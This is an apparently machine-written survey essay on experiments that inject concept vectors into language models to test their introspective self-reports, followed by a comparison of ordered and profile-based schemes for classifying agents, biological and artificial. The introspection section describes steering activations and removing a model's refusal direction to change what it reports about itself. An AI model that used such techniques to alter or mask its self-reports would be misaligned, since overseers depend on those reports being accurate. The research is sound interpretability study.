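Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, devised a test in which the experimenter knows what a correct self-report would be. As a language model processes text, each layer of its network produces a set of numbers called activations. To find a pattern for a concept such as bread, Lindsey recorded the activations when he asked a model to tell him about bread, and subtracted the average for other words. He then added this pattern to the activations during an unrelated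 conversation:

h′ = h + αv

Here h stands for the original activations at one layer, v for the bread pattern and α for the strength of the injection. Lindsey told the model that he might inject a thought, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. To succeed, the model had to report the injection and name the concept. It also had to notice the injection before writing the word, because otherwise it could have inferred the concept from its own output.

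With injections at the best layer and strength, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. None of the publicly released Claude models Lindsey tested reported an injection in 100 trials without one. He also asked unrelated questions to which the answer was "no", and found that injections did not make the models say "yes" more often.

Most trials failed. Models usually missed weak injections, and strong ones could dominate the answer or make it unintelligible. After an injection of "ocean", one model denied detecting anything and continued, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, only 2 of 50 answers suggested it was aware of the injected concept.

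In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with two large open models and 821 concepts. The models often reported an injection but named the wrong concept. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". If the models could tell what was in their activations, we would expect their wrong guesses to be related to the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is, and that they name the concept correctly only because the injection makes them more likely to talk about it.

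In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar and colleagues (2026) studied how Gemma3-27B detects injected disturbances. They found internal features that make "no" the default answer, and others that suppress that answer when there is a disturbance. Before the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, the model reported an injection on about 42% of trials whether or not there had been one. Another model, OLMo-3.1-32B, first became able to tell the difference after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The researchers suspected that training models to refuse requests also teaches them to deny having internal states, so they removed the pattern in Gemma's activations associated with refusal. Gemma then reported far more injections.

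| Study and model | Reported an injection | Also named it correctly | False reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey: Claude Opus 4.1 | at least about 20% | about 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Lederman and Mahowald: Qwen3-235B | up to 53.9% | up to 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Lederman and Mahowald: Llama 3.1 405B | up to 31.7% | up to 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Macar and colleagues: Gemma3-27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Macar and colleagues: Gemma3-27B without the refusal pattern | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

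The rates don't provide a ranking, because the studies injected at different layers and strengths. The zero rates of false reports are also uncertain, because a model that made false reports 9% of the time would have about a 6% chance of making none in 30 trials. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may do better or worse.

### What the models detect

An injection might push a model towards saying "yes". *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) concludes that such a general shift can fully explain apparent success on the yes-or-no question. Lederman and Mahowald found little sign of a general bias in their models, but they found more specific ones. At one layer and strength, in 29% of trials, Qwen claimed to feel as though it had hands. In 16.3% of coherent trials at the same setting, it answered "yes" to an absurd question about someone injecting thoughts into a cow. It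 reported injected thoughts more often than it gave either of these answers, so bias probably explains only part of the result.

*Detecting the Disturbance* also reports a result that a bias towards "yes" could not produce. When the experimenters disturbed the activations for one of ten sentences, a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, identified the disturbed sentence far more often than chance, but only when the disturbance was in an early layer.

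Singh and colleagues tested whether models respond specifically to injections or to anything unusual. They added trials in which they injected nothing but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Two models that had passed a version of Lindsey's test, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, frequently reported these prompts as injected thoughts. When the models could also answer that someone had manipulated the text, Llama did little better than chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. The researchers could not run this test on the models Lindsey used because they lacked the necessary access.

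A model that confuses the two kinds of manipulation might still be monitoring itself because, as Singh and colleagues point out, a system could represent its own state without knowing what caused it. They add that success would not prove self-monitoring, since a simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever some number in the network exceeded a limit. These reports would be accurate and depend on an internal state, but the program would not represent that state as its own. Lindsey also requires an internal representation of the state being reported, and accepts that he has only indirect evidence for one.

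The features that Macar and colleagues found may be a more complicated alarm of this kind, or they may be part of self-monitoring. Which they are depends on what else the model can do with the signal. For example, if the model used the signal to discount a conclusion it had reached during the disturbance, without anyone asking about injections, the features would be more than an alarm.

### Why a fluent self-description is weak evidence

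Language models learn from text in which people describe their thoughts, so a model could produce similar descriptions whether or not it monitored anything. Suppose a model that monitors its states would give a fluent account of them 95% of the time, and a model that doesn't would do so 90% of the time. Such an account would then multiply the odds that the model monitors itself by only 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. Even a true description may not come from monitoring. In Lindsey's example, a model correctly calls itself a transformer, a type of neural network, because it was trained to say so.

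In another experiment, Lindsey made it look as if the model had answered a question with a random word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Opus 4.1 usually called the word an accident. If Lindsey had injected the pattern for "bread" into its activations before the forced answer, the model was more likely to say that it had intended the word, and it gave a fluent but false explanation of why bread had come to mind. The claim of intention depended on an internal state, which is some evidence that the model had access to that state.

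A model can also report its own states correctly by using the input alone. Ji-An and colleagues showed models sentences with labels calculated from the models' own activations, and the models learned to predict the labels of new sentences. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers could predict such labels equally well from the words, without access to the model's later activations. When they used labels unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the models were only slightly more accurate than if they had always given the more common label.

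People make similar mistakes. Singh and colleagues cite research by Nisbett and Wilson showing that people often invent explanations of their own behaviour. A person's account of her reasons is therefore also weak evidence, unless we can check whether the account would change if the reasons did.

### Reflection and consciousness

All four abilities are defined functionally, by what a state responds to and what it affects, so evidence for them doesn't settle whether the system has experiences. According to higher-order theories of consciousness, a mental state is conscious when the system represents itself, in a suitable way, as being in that state. Someone who accepts such a theory may take strong evidence of self-monitoring in a language model as evidence that it is conscious, while someone who thinks consciousness depends on living tissue can accept the same evidence and reject the conclusion.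 *Towards a comparative science of emotion* makes a similar point about animals, saying that metacognition is often considered a marker of consciousness but that the link is still actively disputed.

Researchers can also study reflection without first agreeing on a theory of consciousness. According to Hampton, monkeys can indicate where an image appeared even when they fail to report that it appeared. People with the corresponding condition, blindsight, say they see nothing. An experimenter can find out which kinds of information a monkey can monitor without knowing what, if anything, the monkey experiences. Lindsey similarly makes no claim about whether language models have subjective experience.

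Whether acting for reasons requires consciousness is more disputed. Some philosophers think a person must be able to bring her reasons consciously to mind. Dung instead proposes a functional requirement, that she can represent them as reasons and approve or reject them. He acknowledges that it is controversial to assume that acting for reasons doesn't require consciousness. If he is wrong, a system might pass every behavioural test of endorsing and rejecting reasons without acting for reasons, but the tests would still show which considerations could change its decisions.

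## Ordering agents into types

Some capacities depend on others. A monkey can't monitor its memory unless it has one, and a robot can't compare two plans unless it can form a plan. People who classify agents into ordered types assume a similar dependence at every step, so that each type has all the capacities of the type below it and at least one more.

If capacities come in a strict order, an agent that has one capacity also has every lower one, which excludes most combinations. Five capacities, each present or absent, can combine in 2⁵ = 32 ways, but a strict order allows only six: none, the lowest alone, the lowest two, and so on up to all five. Anyone who knew an agent's type would then know which of the five capacities it had. But a single system that has a higher capacity and lacks a lower one is enough to show that the order isn't strict.

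### Four ordered schemes

Russell and Norvig's textbook orders agent programs by the information they use to choose an action. Suppose the agent is a robot vacuum cleaner. As a simple reflex agent, it responds only to what it senses now, sucking up dirt and turning away from walls. A model-based reflex agent also keeps track of what it can't currently sense, such as which rooms it has cleaned. A goal-based agent has a description of the situation it is trying to reach and considers which actions would lead there, so the robot can plan a route through the remaining rooms. A utility-based agent also has a measure of how good each outcome is.

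The difference between goals and utilities matters when aims conflict. Suppose a quick route has a 70% chance of getting the whole floor clean and takes 20 minutes, while a careful route has a 95% chance and takes 40. The goal of a clean floor doesn't determine how much time the extra reliability is worth. If a clean floor adds 10 to the score and each minute subtracts 0.1, the quick route scores 7 − 2 = 5 and the careful one 9.5 − 4 = 5.5, so the robot should take the careful route. If each minute subtracts 0.2, the scores are 3 and 1.5, and it should take the quick one. A designer can add learning to any of the four types, so Russell and Norvig do not make it a fifth step.

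*Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution* (Godfrey-Smith, 2018) examines Dennett's "tower of generate and test", which orders creatures by how they find out which actions work. Each storey is a way of producing options and discarding the bad ones. Darwinian creatures adapt only through natural selection over generations. Skinnerian creatures also try out actions during their own lives and repeat the ones that bring rewards. Popperian creatures can test an action internally and reject it without performing it. Gregorian creatures use language and other social tools, and so benefit from what others have already tried.

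In *The Evolution of Agency* (2022), the psychologist Michael Tomasello orders agents by how they control their decisions. He describes all of them as feedback control systems that pursue goals, decide how to act and monitor the results. He assigns each type to an ancestor of humans. Early vertebrates were goal-directed agents. Early mammals were intentional agents, with an added executive tier for planning and controlling behaviour. Early apes were rational agents. According to emptywheel's *Socially Normative Agency*, a commentary on his work, great apes have a reflective tier that monitors the executive tier and can interrupt an action to solve a problem. Early humans became socially normative agents, who form joint goals and hold one another to them. In the commentary's example, if one of two three-year-olds abandons a shared task, the other protests that "we don't do that".

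Rosslenbroich, Kümmell and Bembé (2024), in *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms*, start much lower. They define agency as the autonomous activity by which an organism maintains itself and operates in its environment, and they distinguish five levels:

- Level 1, organismic agency, consists of the processes that keep an organism alive, such as metabolism and the upkeep of cell membranes.
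- Level 2, ontogenetic agency, is growth towards maturity.
- Level 3, directed agency, covers reflexes, instincts and other direct responses, such as a bacterium following a nutrient.
- Level 4, directed agency with extended flexibility, is the ability to choose between different ways of reaching a goal. A hunting lion can change its approach or give up.
- Level 5, agency with a preconceived goal, involves aims that don't depend on the present situation. A person who has just eaten can plan Thursday's dinner, whereas a lion that has just eaten will not plan a hunt for the day after tomorrow.

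Kagan and colleagues' classes of information processing, Sloman's layers and the 1943 classification of purposeful behaviour are further ordered schemes.

### Where the schemes fail to match

The table shows where each scheme has a step for a given capacity. The alignment is only approximate.

| What the step adds | Russell and Norvig | Dennett | Tomasello | Rosslenbroich and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
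| Keeping a body alive | none | none | none | level 1 |
| Growth towards maturity | none | none | none | level 2 |
| Built-in responses | simple reflex | Darwinian | below the lowest type | level 3 |
| Tracking what is out of sight | model-based | none | none | none |
| Learning by trial and error | can be added to any type | Skinnerian | none | none |
| Flexible pursuit of a goal | goal-based | none | goal-directed | level 4 |
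| Predicting what actions lead to | goal-based | Popperian | intentional | level 4 or 5 |
| Trading outcomes against each other | utility-based | none | none | none |
| Monitoring one's own decisions | none | none | rational | none |
| Language, joint goals or norms | none | Gregorian | socially normative | part of level 5 |

The two orderings differ most clearly on learning, which defines a storey in Dennett's tower but can be added to any type of agent in the textbook. A robot that adjusts its reflexes in response to reward resembles a Skinnerian creature, although it has no model or explicit goal. *E. coli* is Darwinian, since nobody has shown that it learns by trial and error, but it isn't a simple reflex agent because it has a memory of the past few seconds.

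The schemes also start in different places. OpenEvo's *Tomasello's Feedback Control Model for understanding the evolution of agency* lists "animate (non-agentive) actors" below the goal-directed agents, so some living things are not agents. Rosslenbroich and colleagues hold that there is no life without agency. They see no reason to start with reptiles, as they take Tomasello to do, when fish and some invertebrates also behave in sophisticated ways. This objection is partly unfair, because Tomasello set out to classify the ancestors of humans, which don't include bees, for example. Rosslenbroich and colleagues match his goal-directed and intentional agents with their level 4, and his rational and normative agents with levels 4 and 5, so their comparison isn't one to one.

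It is also unclear whether the types apply to whole animals or to particular activities. Tomasello uses squirrels as a model of intentional agents, but Rosslenbroich and colleagues think a squirrel's nut-burying follows a fixed pattern, which would put it at level 3. After a little training, a rat stops pressing a lever for food it has come to dislike, as a Popperian creature would, but after much more training it may keep pressing, like a merely Skinnerian one. The rat still has the general ability to predict outcomes, so a type often describes how an animal controls one activity at one time.

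### Several criteria, or changes in architecture

*A Systematic Approach to Autonomous Agents* (Dodig-Crnkovic and Burgin, 2024) classifies each agent by seven separate criteria rather than placing all agents in a single order: cognition, mobility, interaction, autonomy, learning, cooperation and the kind of algorithm the agent uses. Under cognition, for example, an agent may be a reflex agent or may use a model, inference, prediction or evaluation. Under learning, it may learn fully, only remember, or not learn.

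The scheme has five classes under cognition, four under mobility and three under each of the other five criteria. If an agent fell into exactly one class under each criterion, there would be 5 × 4 × 3⁵ = 4,860 combinations. The real number differs because some classes overlap and the criteria aren't fully independent. An agent that organises its activity around predictions, for example, can't be a pure reflex agent. But the scheme still allows for agents that can't be ranked in a single order. A robot vacuum cleaner with a stored map uses a model, moves and works alone. Members of a team of language-model agents may use inference and collaborate but have no moving parts. Neither kind of agent dominates the other, meaning that neither is at least as high on every criterion and higher on at least one.

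An earlier version of the classification also includes some dependencies between capacities. In *A Systematic Approach to Artificial Agents*, Burgin and Dodig-Crnkovic (2009) say that a reflex agent needs only a table of conditions and responses, whereas every other cognitive type needs memory, and that prediction and evaluation don't necessarily involve inference. One capacity can therefore depend on another without all capacities forming a single order.

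Barron, Halina and Klein (2023), in *Transitions in cognitive evolution*, order nervous systems by how information flows through them, not by what animals can do. They describe five architectures:

- In a decentralised system, such as a hydra's nerve net, local connections link sensing to movement.
- In a centralised system, such as a flatworm's, information from the senses passes through a brain that coordinates the whole body.
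- In a recurrent system, such as an insect's, later stages feed back into earlier ones. Activity can therefore persist, which helps the insect to learn relationships between events separated in time.
- In a laminated system, found in vertebrates and in cephalopods such as octopuses, several recurrent systems work in parallel on the same information. One may select a goal while another refines the movement.
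- In a reflective system, which they attribute to humans, the brain can represent and change its own flow of control.

"Reflection" is used here in its computer science sense, meaning a program's ability to inspect and modify its own code. A system could have this ability without evaluating whether its goals are worth pursuing.

Barron and colleagues object that schemes based on capacities make it hard to explain how a transition began. Language is very useful once everyone has it, but natural selection can't favour a change because it will be useful to distant descendants. They suggest that new architectures first spread because they did existing tasks more efficiently. A recurrent network can pass information through the same neurons several times, whereas a network without feedback needs extra layers. An animal with a new architecture might gain no new ability at first, but its descendants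 could evolve abilities that weren't possible before.

If this is right, two animals could have the same capacities but stand on opposite sides of a transition. Barron and colleagues therefore say there is "no easy mapping" between other schemes and theirs. *Early transitions in the evolution of cognition*, which also concerns nervous systems, finds that Barron and colleagues' first two transitions correspond closely to steps in its own account, but their later ones only loosely.

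### Does evolution build towers?

Evolution gives us a reason to expect inclusion, because it produces new organisms by modifying existing ones. If an ancestral lineage had to evolve one capacity before another, and its descendants kept both, every descendant with the later capacity also has the earlier one. Godfrey-Smith calls this pattern "tower-like" and asks where it occurs among animals.

He adds a type that Dennett's tower lacks, Humean creatures, which learn by classical conditioning, as Pavlov's dogs did when they learned that a bell predicted food. To learn this way, an animal must register that one event follows another, but it needn't notice whether its own actions bring good results. The dogs already had a response to food and started to produce it when the bell rang. Skinnerian learning requires more, because the animal must register what its actions lead to and change how it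 acts as a result.

A 2013 review of learning in invertebrates fits this order. Researchers have found classical conditioning in nearly every major group of animals with a left and a right side, including in a nematode worm with only 302 neurons, but trial-and-error learning in far fewer, among them bees, crabs and crickets. They have shown that spiders and some worms can learn by classical conditioning, but not by trial and error. If we take the review at face value, Skinnerian creatures are a strict subset of Humean ones.

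This evidence has two weaknesses. Experimenters may have failed to find a form of learning because they used the wrong stimuli, or may never have published a negative result. The two forms of learning are also hard to separate in practice. When a rat presses a lever more often after getting food, it may have learned that the experience of pressing predicts food. Godfrey-Smith replies that this prediction alone would only lead the rat to expect food after a press, so something else has to make it press.

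He sees no reason in principle why an animal couldn't learn from rewards without classical conditioning. Classical conditioning may be so useful, and so easy to evolve, that no such animal exists. Every animal that learns from rewards would then also be capable of classical conditioning, but not because learning from rewards requires it.

Above the Skinnerian type, the tower probably becomes a network, in which animals can have some abilities without others. Honeybees trained to choose the larger of two shapes can apply the rule to new sizes, even when the smaller shape is more like the one they chose in training. They can also find their way home in a way that suggests they have a mental map. But Godfrey-Smith doubts that bees have a rich concept of cause, which would let an animal see the wind shake fruit from a branch and realise that it could shake the branch itself. In a test of this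 kind of reasoning, two-year-old children succeeded and New Caledonian crows failed, although the crows could learn from rewards. Red-footed tortoises and stingrays can imitate, but it wouldn't be surprising if they couldn't form maps or use abstract rules.

Philosophers also disagree about which animals are Popperian. Dennett sometimes counts any creature that uses information to filter its actions before trying them, which would include fish. Godfrey-Smith objects that classical conditioning is enough for this. He requires the animal to assess the consequences of an action internally, and thinks it isn't completely clear that any animals except humans do so. The rats that stopped pressing for food they disliked are some evidence that other animals do, at least for a single step.

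Imitation is a particular problem for an order that puts learning from others last. In a model by the anthropologist Alan Rogers, animals can either learn by trial and error or copy one another, and the right behaviour changes from time to time. Suppose the right behaviour brings a benefit of 10 and finding it by trial and error reduces that benefit by 2, so each learner ends up with 8. When nearly everyone else is a learner, a copier gets almost 10, so copying spreads. As copying becomes common, more copiers imitate other copiers whose behaviour is out of date. Copying stops spreading when copiers get the right behaviour only 80% of the time, because their average benefit is then 0.8 × 10 = 8, the same as a learner's.

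The average is then 8, the same as before anyone copied. Imitation can therefore evolve from trial-and-error learning without any internal testing of actions, and need not leave the population better adapted. This doesn't show that language could have evolved the same way, because Gregorian creatures pass on tools for thinking as well as actions to copy. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that simple social learning is often just associative learning in the presence of others. If so, imitation may not need its own type.

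Tomasello orders the types of agency differently for evolution and childhood. His later book *Agency and Cognitive Development* proposes that infants are goal-directed from birth, become intentional and joint agents at 9–12 months, and become metacognitive and collective agents at 3–4 years. In his account of evolution, joint agency comes after the rational agency of apes, which includes monitoring decisions. If this monitoring corresponds to the metacognition of three-year-olds, children acquire it after joint agency, the reverse of the evolutionary order.

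Biological levels can also be skipped or lost. According to Rosslenbroich and colleagues, single-celled organisms mainly show levels 1 and 3, although some also grow and develop after dividing. Cells in animal tissues have largely lost level 3 because they act as parts of the whole body. Yet in some experiments, cells removed from normal tissue found their way through mazes. In this case, cells stopped using an old capacity as the body gained new ones.

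These exceptions do little to undermine Dennett's tower as a rough guide. Dennett (2018) says it marks a few landmark differences in "idealized, oversimplified terms". Others have proposed more storeys. In *Walterian Creatures*, the roboticist Alan Winfield (2007) proposed one named after the builder of an early autonomous robot. An extra storey refines the order, but an animal that had the abilities of a higher storey without those of a lower one would count directly against it.

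### Designed systems need not follow the order

Engineers can build a higher capacity without building the ones that came before it in evolution. A chess program with handwritten rules can plan a win, but it has no metabolism and doesn't grow, so it lacks levels 1 and 2 of the biological scheme. It also tests actions internally, as a Popperian creature does, but doesn't learn by trial and error.

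Even the textbook's order is not strict, because a goal-based agent can lack the stored record of the world that distinguishes a model-based reflex agent from a simple one. For example, a chess program can analyse a single position without keeping track of anything it can't currently observe, provided that the position includes details such as whether castling is still allowed. The program needs a model of how each move changes the board, and working memory for its search, but it can erase that memory after every move.

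A language model that answers one question can give the arguments for and against two plans, but it doesn't start the comparison on its own, pursue either plan or check whether the chosen plan worked. Comparing plans in words evidently doesn't require the ability to carry one out. Software that runs the model in a loop with tools can add this ability later, which reverses Tomasello's order. Developers also usually train such models on a large amount of human writing before training them with rewards, so the models draw on human culture, as Gregorian creatures do, before they learn by trial and error.

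The architectural order also has a counterexample, the ordinary stored-program computer. Barron and colleagues point out that such computers are capable of what they call reflection, although self-modifying programs are rare. A computer can reflect in this sense with one processor that carries out one instruction at a time, without the parallel subsystems of a laminated brain.

Defenders of the biological schemes can reply that they never meant to classify machines. Rosslenbroich and colleagues say that psychological agency always presupposes a living organism, so on their definition a chess program isn't an agent and can't be an agent that lacks the lower levels. This reply keeps the scheme consistent only by making life part of the meaning of agency. It gives no reason to think that the capacity to plan requires a metabolism. Defenders could add that living people wrote the chess program,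 but then the program depends on its programmers' metabolism and still has none of its own.

### Uses of an ordered scheme

An ordered scheme is useful for stating which capacities depend on others, as long as one asks why each dependency holds. Some dependencies follow from the meanings of the terms, so they apply equally to a rat and a robot. For example, no system can learn without some form of memory. Similarly, Brizio and Tirassa distinguish Intentional organisms, whose minds are about things in the world, from non-Intentional ones, and treat "meta-Intentional" organisms as a subtype of the Intentional, so every meta-Intentional organism is Intentional by definition. Other dependencies hold only for some agents. Planning depends on metabolism in the organisms we know, but chess programs plan without it.

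Biologists can also use an order to form testable hypotheses. If Skinnerian creatures are always Humean, no animal should learn from rewards but not by classical conditioning. The order also helps biologists estimate when capacities evolved. Classical conditioning may have evolved about 600 million years ago if it arose once among animals with a left and a right side. One study reports it in a sea anemone, whose lineage split off earlier. If that result holds up and the capacity had a single origin, it must be older. Some early animals would then have been learning about events around them before the first known fossils with legs, claws or sophisticated eyes.

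A single type is also easier to assign than a long list of grades, which helps when evidence is limited. *Moral considerability of brain organoids from the perspective of computational architecture* applies Barron and colleagues' five architectures to brain organoids, small pieces of brain-like tissue grown in the laboratory. It compares flat cultures of neurons with decentralised nervous systems, a comparison that doesn't require the tissue to behave like an animal. This can suggest which capacities to look for, but researchers still have to test for them, because cultured tissue did not evolve as a working animal and may lack capacities that animals with a similar architecture have.

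## Describing agents by profiles

A strict order can't accommodate both a chess program that plans but has no metabolism and a bacterium that has a metabolism but can't plan. A profile avoids this problem because it grades each dimension separately. Anyone who uses profiles has to decide which dimensions to include and what we can conclude about two agents from their grades.

### Dung's five dimensions

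Dung represents a system's agency as a point in a space with five dimensions:

- Goal-directedness. At the minimal level, attributing goals to the system helps to predict what it does. At the high level, the system is capable of goal-directed control, and not only of habit.
- Autonomy, the ability to start one's own activity and, at the high level, to rely more on learning than on built-in knowledge.
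- Efficacy, the ability to affect the world without human help or supervision.
- Planning, which depends on how far ahead the system can plan.
- Intentionality, the ability to act for reasons.

Dung takes the minimal kind of goal-directedness from Dennett, but he regards goals as patterns in behaviour that exist whether or not anyone looks for them. A pocket calculator doesn't qualify because it doesn't keep seeking out any state, so saying that it wants to give correct answers doesn't help anyone predict it. All living things qualify, as do chess programs and, in his view, large language models, whose goal he describes as predicting text accurately.

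Intentionality is the most demanding dimension. Dung adopts Newen and Starzak's account of what it takes to have beliefs. A system's information must be separate enough from its motives that the system can combine the same information with different motives. The information must also have some internal structure, such as parts that stand for objects and properties, and it must change in response to new evidence. Dung thinks some artificial systems might already meet these conditions, or soon will. But he doesn't think beliefs are enough for intentionality, because the system's reasons must also be its own, which may take reflection.

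Even bacteria have some goal-directedness, autonomy and efficacy, so these three dimensions do little to distinguish one animal from another. They are more useful for distinguishing AI systems, because a language model without tools has a goal in Dung's minimal sense but lacks autonomy and efficacy.

### Why goal-directedness comes first

Dung holds that a system with no goals must also score zero on the other four dimensions. This is easy to argue for planning and intentionality, since a plan needs a goal and a reason for acting has to be connected to one. It is harder to argue for autonomy and efficacy. A robot that chose all its movements at random would start moving without a prompt and could knock over a vase without help. Dung concedes that, strictly speaking, such a robot might behave autonomously and efficaciously, but replies that its behaviour would have no systematic purpose and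 that real independence arguably means pursuing goals of one's own.

This gives him a simple test. A system that isn't even minimally goal-directed isn't an agent, so the other dimensions don't need checking. But the test discards information. The random robot gets five zeros, the same as a table, although only the robot can break the vase. It would be better to grade the robot's autonomy and efficacy as they are and say separately that nothing without a goal counts as an agent. This would exclude the same systems and keep the difference between the robot and the table.

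Dung considers the other four dimensions conceptually independent, so a system could be high on any of them and low on the rest. But grades on different dimensions can depend on the same facts. Learning raises a system's autonomy and is also necessary for his minimal level of planning. A need for human help can lower both autonomy and efficacy. Adding up the five grades would therefore count some facts twice.

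### The virtues Dung claims

Dung defends his account as useful, and leaves open whether usefulness is a sign that the account is true or all we should ask of it. He says it applies to agents of any origin and any material, and gives agency an explanatory role distinct from those of intelligence and sentience. He also says it fits how people already use the word, is determinate enough for researchers to apply, and is informative.

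Dung assumes that artificial agents are conceptually possible, because an account that excluded them could not describe how AI systems differ. Someone who thinks, as Jaeger does, that only self-producing systems have goals will not see this neutrality about origin and material as a virtue. Dung accepts that agency might turn out to require biology, but he wants that to be an empirical discovery, not a consequence of the definition.

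His claim that agency is distinct from intelligence and sentience is more persuasive, since bacteria are minimal agents on his account but seem neither intelligent nor sentient. The claim about usage is also reasonable, since every dimension comes from earlier work on agency, though a definition assembled from many theories will resemble each of them a little.

To support determinacy, Dung describes what would count as evidence for a grade. For example, we know that AlphaGo has some ability to plan because it simulates continuations of the game before it moves, and that a chatbot can't plan far ahead if it can't carry anything over from one conversation to the next. However, he doesn't say how much a system must learn to be highly autonomous, so two researchers who agree about the facts could still assign different grades.

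A profile is more informative than a definition that only separates agents from non-agents, which distinguishes two cases. If each of the five dimensions had three levels (none, low and high), there would be 3⁵ = 243 possible profiles. Dung rates a system without goals as "none" on every dimension, which reduces the number to 1 + 2 × 3⁴ = 163.

### Seven capacities

Chai and Railton list seven capacities:

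1. representing the environment, one's own state and the available behaviours
2. having goals and using internal resources to pursue them
3. assigning expected values to the available behaviours
4. selecting and starting a behaviour, on the basis of these values or other criteria
5. planning and monitoring oneself
6. learning from the difference between what one expected and what happened
7. exercising the other six without outside control

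They reserve episodic memory, logical reasoning, communication, self-reflection and several social abilities for "more sophisticated" agency.

A motion-sensitive light switch has only the most basic disposition, which is to start one of a fixed set of responses. A sponge larva's profile is also low. It has only a precursor of a nervous system and can't plan, but it swims towards light, dodges immediate threats and finds a place to settle on a reef. Chai and Railton's mechanical example is a "smart" vacuum cleaner that learns a map by wandering at random and switches itself on when there is enough dust. They see little reason to deny that the larva and the vacuum cleaner are agents of a limited kind. A grain of sand carried by a current might trace a similar path, but it would not use information or resources to accomplish anything.

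The seven capacities depend on one another. The third, assigning expected values, combines the first two, representation and goals, so no system could be high on it and have neither of them. Chai and Railton see this interdependence as a strength, because the capacities work together to let a system pursue a goal over time. They also suggest that clusters of points in the space might correspond to types of agent. Types and profiles would then be compatible, but researchers would have to find the types by grading many systems instead of assuming them.

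### Two schemes for AI systems

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades AI agents from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, to help governments and companies match safeguards to systems. The autonomy scale is based on the levels engineers use for self-driving cars. At level 2, the system automates a range of tasks, but a person must be ready to take over at any time. At level 4, it performs all tasks by itself in certain circumstances. Goal complexity runs from a single goal pursued fairly directly to goals that the system generates itself without limit. Generality runs from one task, such as a single game, to everything a human mind can do.

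Efficacy depends on how much the system can change its environment and on whether that environment is simulated, "mediated" (meaning that people have to carry out the effects) or physical.

| Impact | Simulated | Mediated | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minor | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Intermediate | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Comprehensive | 3 | 4 | 5 |

They use the four scales to give profiles of AlphaGo, two language models and Waymo's self-driving car.

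| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo pursues one goal through a complicated sequence of moves, but only within one game. The Waymo car has high efficacy because it acts directly on traffic, where mistakes may be irreversible, but it can only drive. Newer models have superseded both of the language models in the table, so their grades illustrate the method rather than what AI can do now. Chai and Railton already discussed Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in the July 2026 update of their paper. They also wrote that most modern AI agents have components for reasoning, planning, memory, tool use and continual adaptation.

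Bent first requires a system to have lasting effects, plan over multiple steps and keep a persistent representation of its environment. Bent then grades each qualifying system as "threshold", "intermediate" or "advanced" on five dimensions: interaction with the environment, complexity of goals, temporal coherence (keeping and updating memories over time), learning, and autonomy.

A standard robot vacuum cleaner is at the threshold level for interaction and goals. It is at the intermediate level for temporal coherence because it stores a map and a cleaning history, and for autonomy because it handles basic errors and returns to its charger. Learning is its weakest dimension because it can't improve with experience. A language-model assistant that manages a user's calendar and travel is intermediate on every dimension except learning, where it is at the threshold.

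Simple chatbots do not meet Bent's minimum requirement for agency, whereas Dung counts any language model complex enough to have the goal of predicting text as a minimal agent. Both describe the chatbot in similar terms, as a system that reacts to prompts and changes little by itself, and they disagree only about what the minimum requirement should be.

A "dimension" can be a choice between categories rather than a grade. In *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, Fourie (2026) classifies agency along three dimensions: moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human. This gives eight kinds of agency, but a collective agent is neither higher nor lower than an individual one. Fourie wants to allow for individual, non-human legal agents without assuming that AI systems are moral agents, and grades would not help with that.

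### What each list leaves out

| Aspect of agency | Dung | Chai and Railton | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Bent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | omitted | representation | no grades of its own | part of interaction |
| Effects on surroundings | efficacy | omitted | efficacy | part of interaction |
| Memory | omitted | episodic memory set aside | omitted | temporal coherence |
| Learning | part of autonomy and planning | learning | omitted | learning |
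| Planning | planning | planning and self-monitoring | part of goal complexity | part of goal complexity |
| Reflection | part of intentionality | mostly set aside | omitted | omitted |
| Operational autonomy | autonomy | autonomy | autonomy | autonomy |
| Range of tasks | omitted | omitted | generality | omitted |
| Self-maintenance | omitted | omitted | omitted | omitted |

Some omissions don't matter for a given purpose. For example, a regulator deciding whether a car needs a human supervisor has little use for a grade in reflection. Other omissions make it hard to describe a common kind of system. Chai and Railton discuss smart glasses that monitor what the wearer is doing and give instructions, which the wearer carries out. A robot that followed the same instructions itself could have the same seven grades as the glasses, because none of the seven capacities covers what a system can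 change without help.

Two accounts can also use the same word for different things. All four accounts include autonomy, but Dung asks whether the system starts its own activity and learns, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel ask how much oversight it needs, and Bent focuses mainly on how it copes with errors. Chai and Railton treat a robot vacuum cleaner's map as something it has learned, but Bent counts the map as memory and rates the robot very low for learning.

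Different accounts can rank the same kinds of system in opposite orders. Dung puts language models without tools below video-game programs on efficacy. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give ChatGPT-3.5 a 2 and AlphaGo a 1, because ChatGPT can influence what people do outside a game. Both views are reasonable, since Dung measures whether a system acts directly, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also measure how much its effects matter. A grade is therefore meaningful only together with the scale it comes from.

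### Dominance

People often say that one system is more of an agent than another without naming a dimension. Dung gives this a definite meaning. For two profiles a and b with k dimensions, a dominates b if

aᵢ ≥ bᵢ for every dimension i, and aᵢ > bᵢ for at least one.

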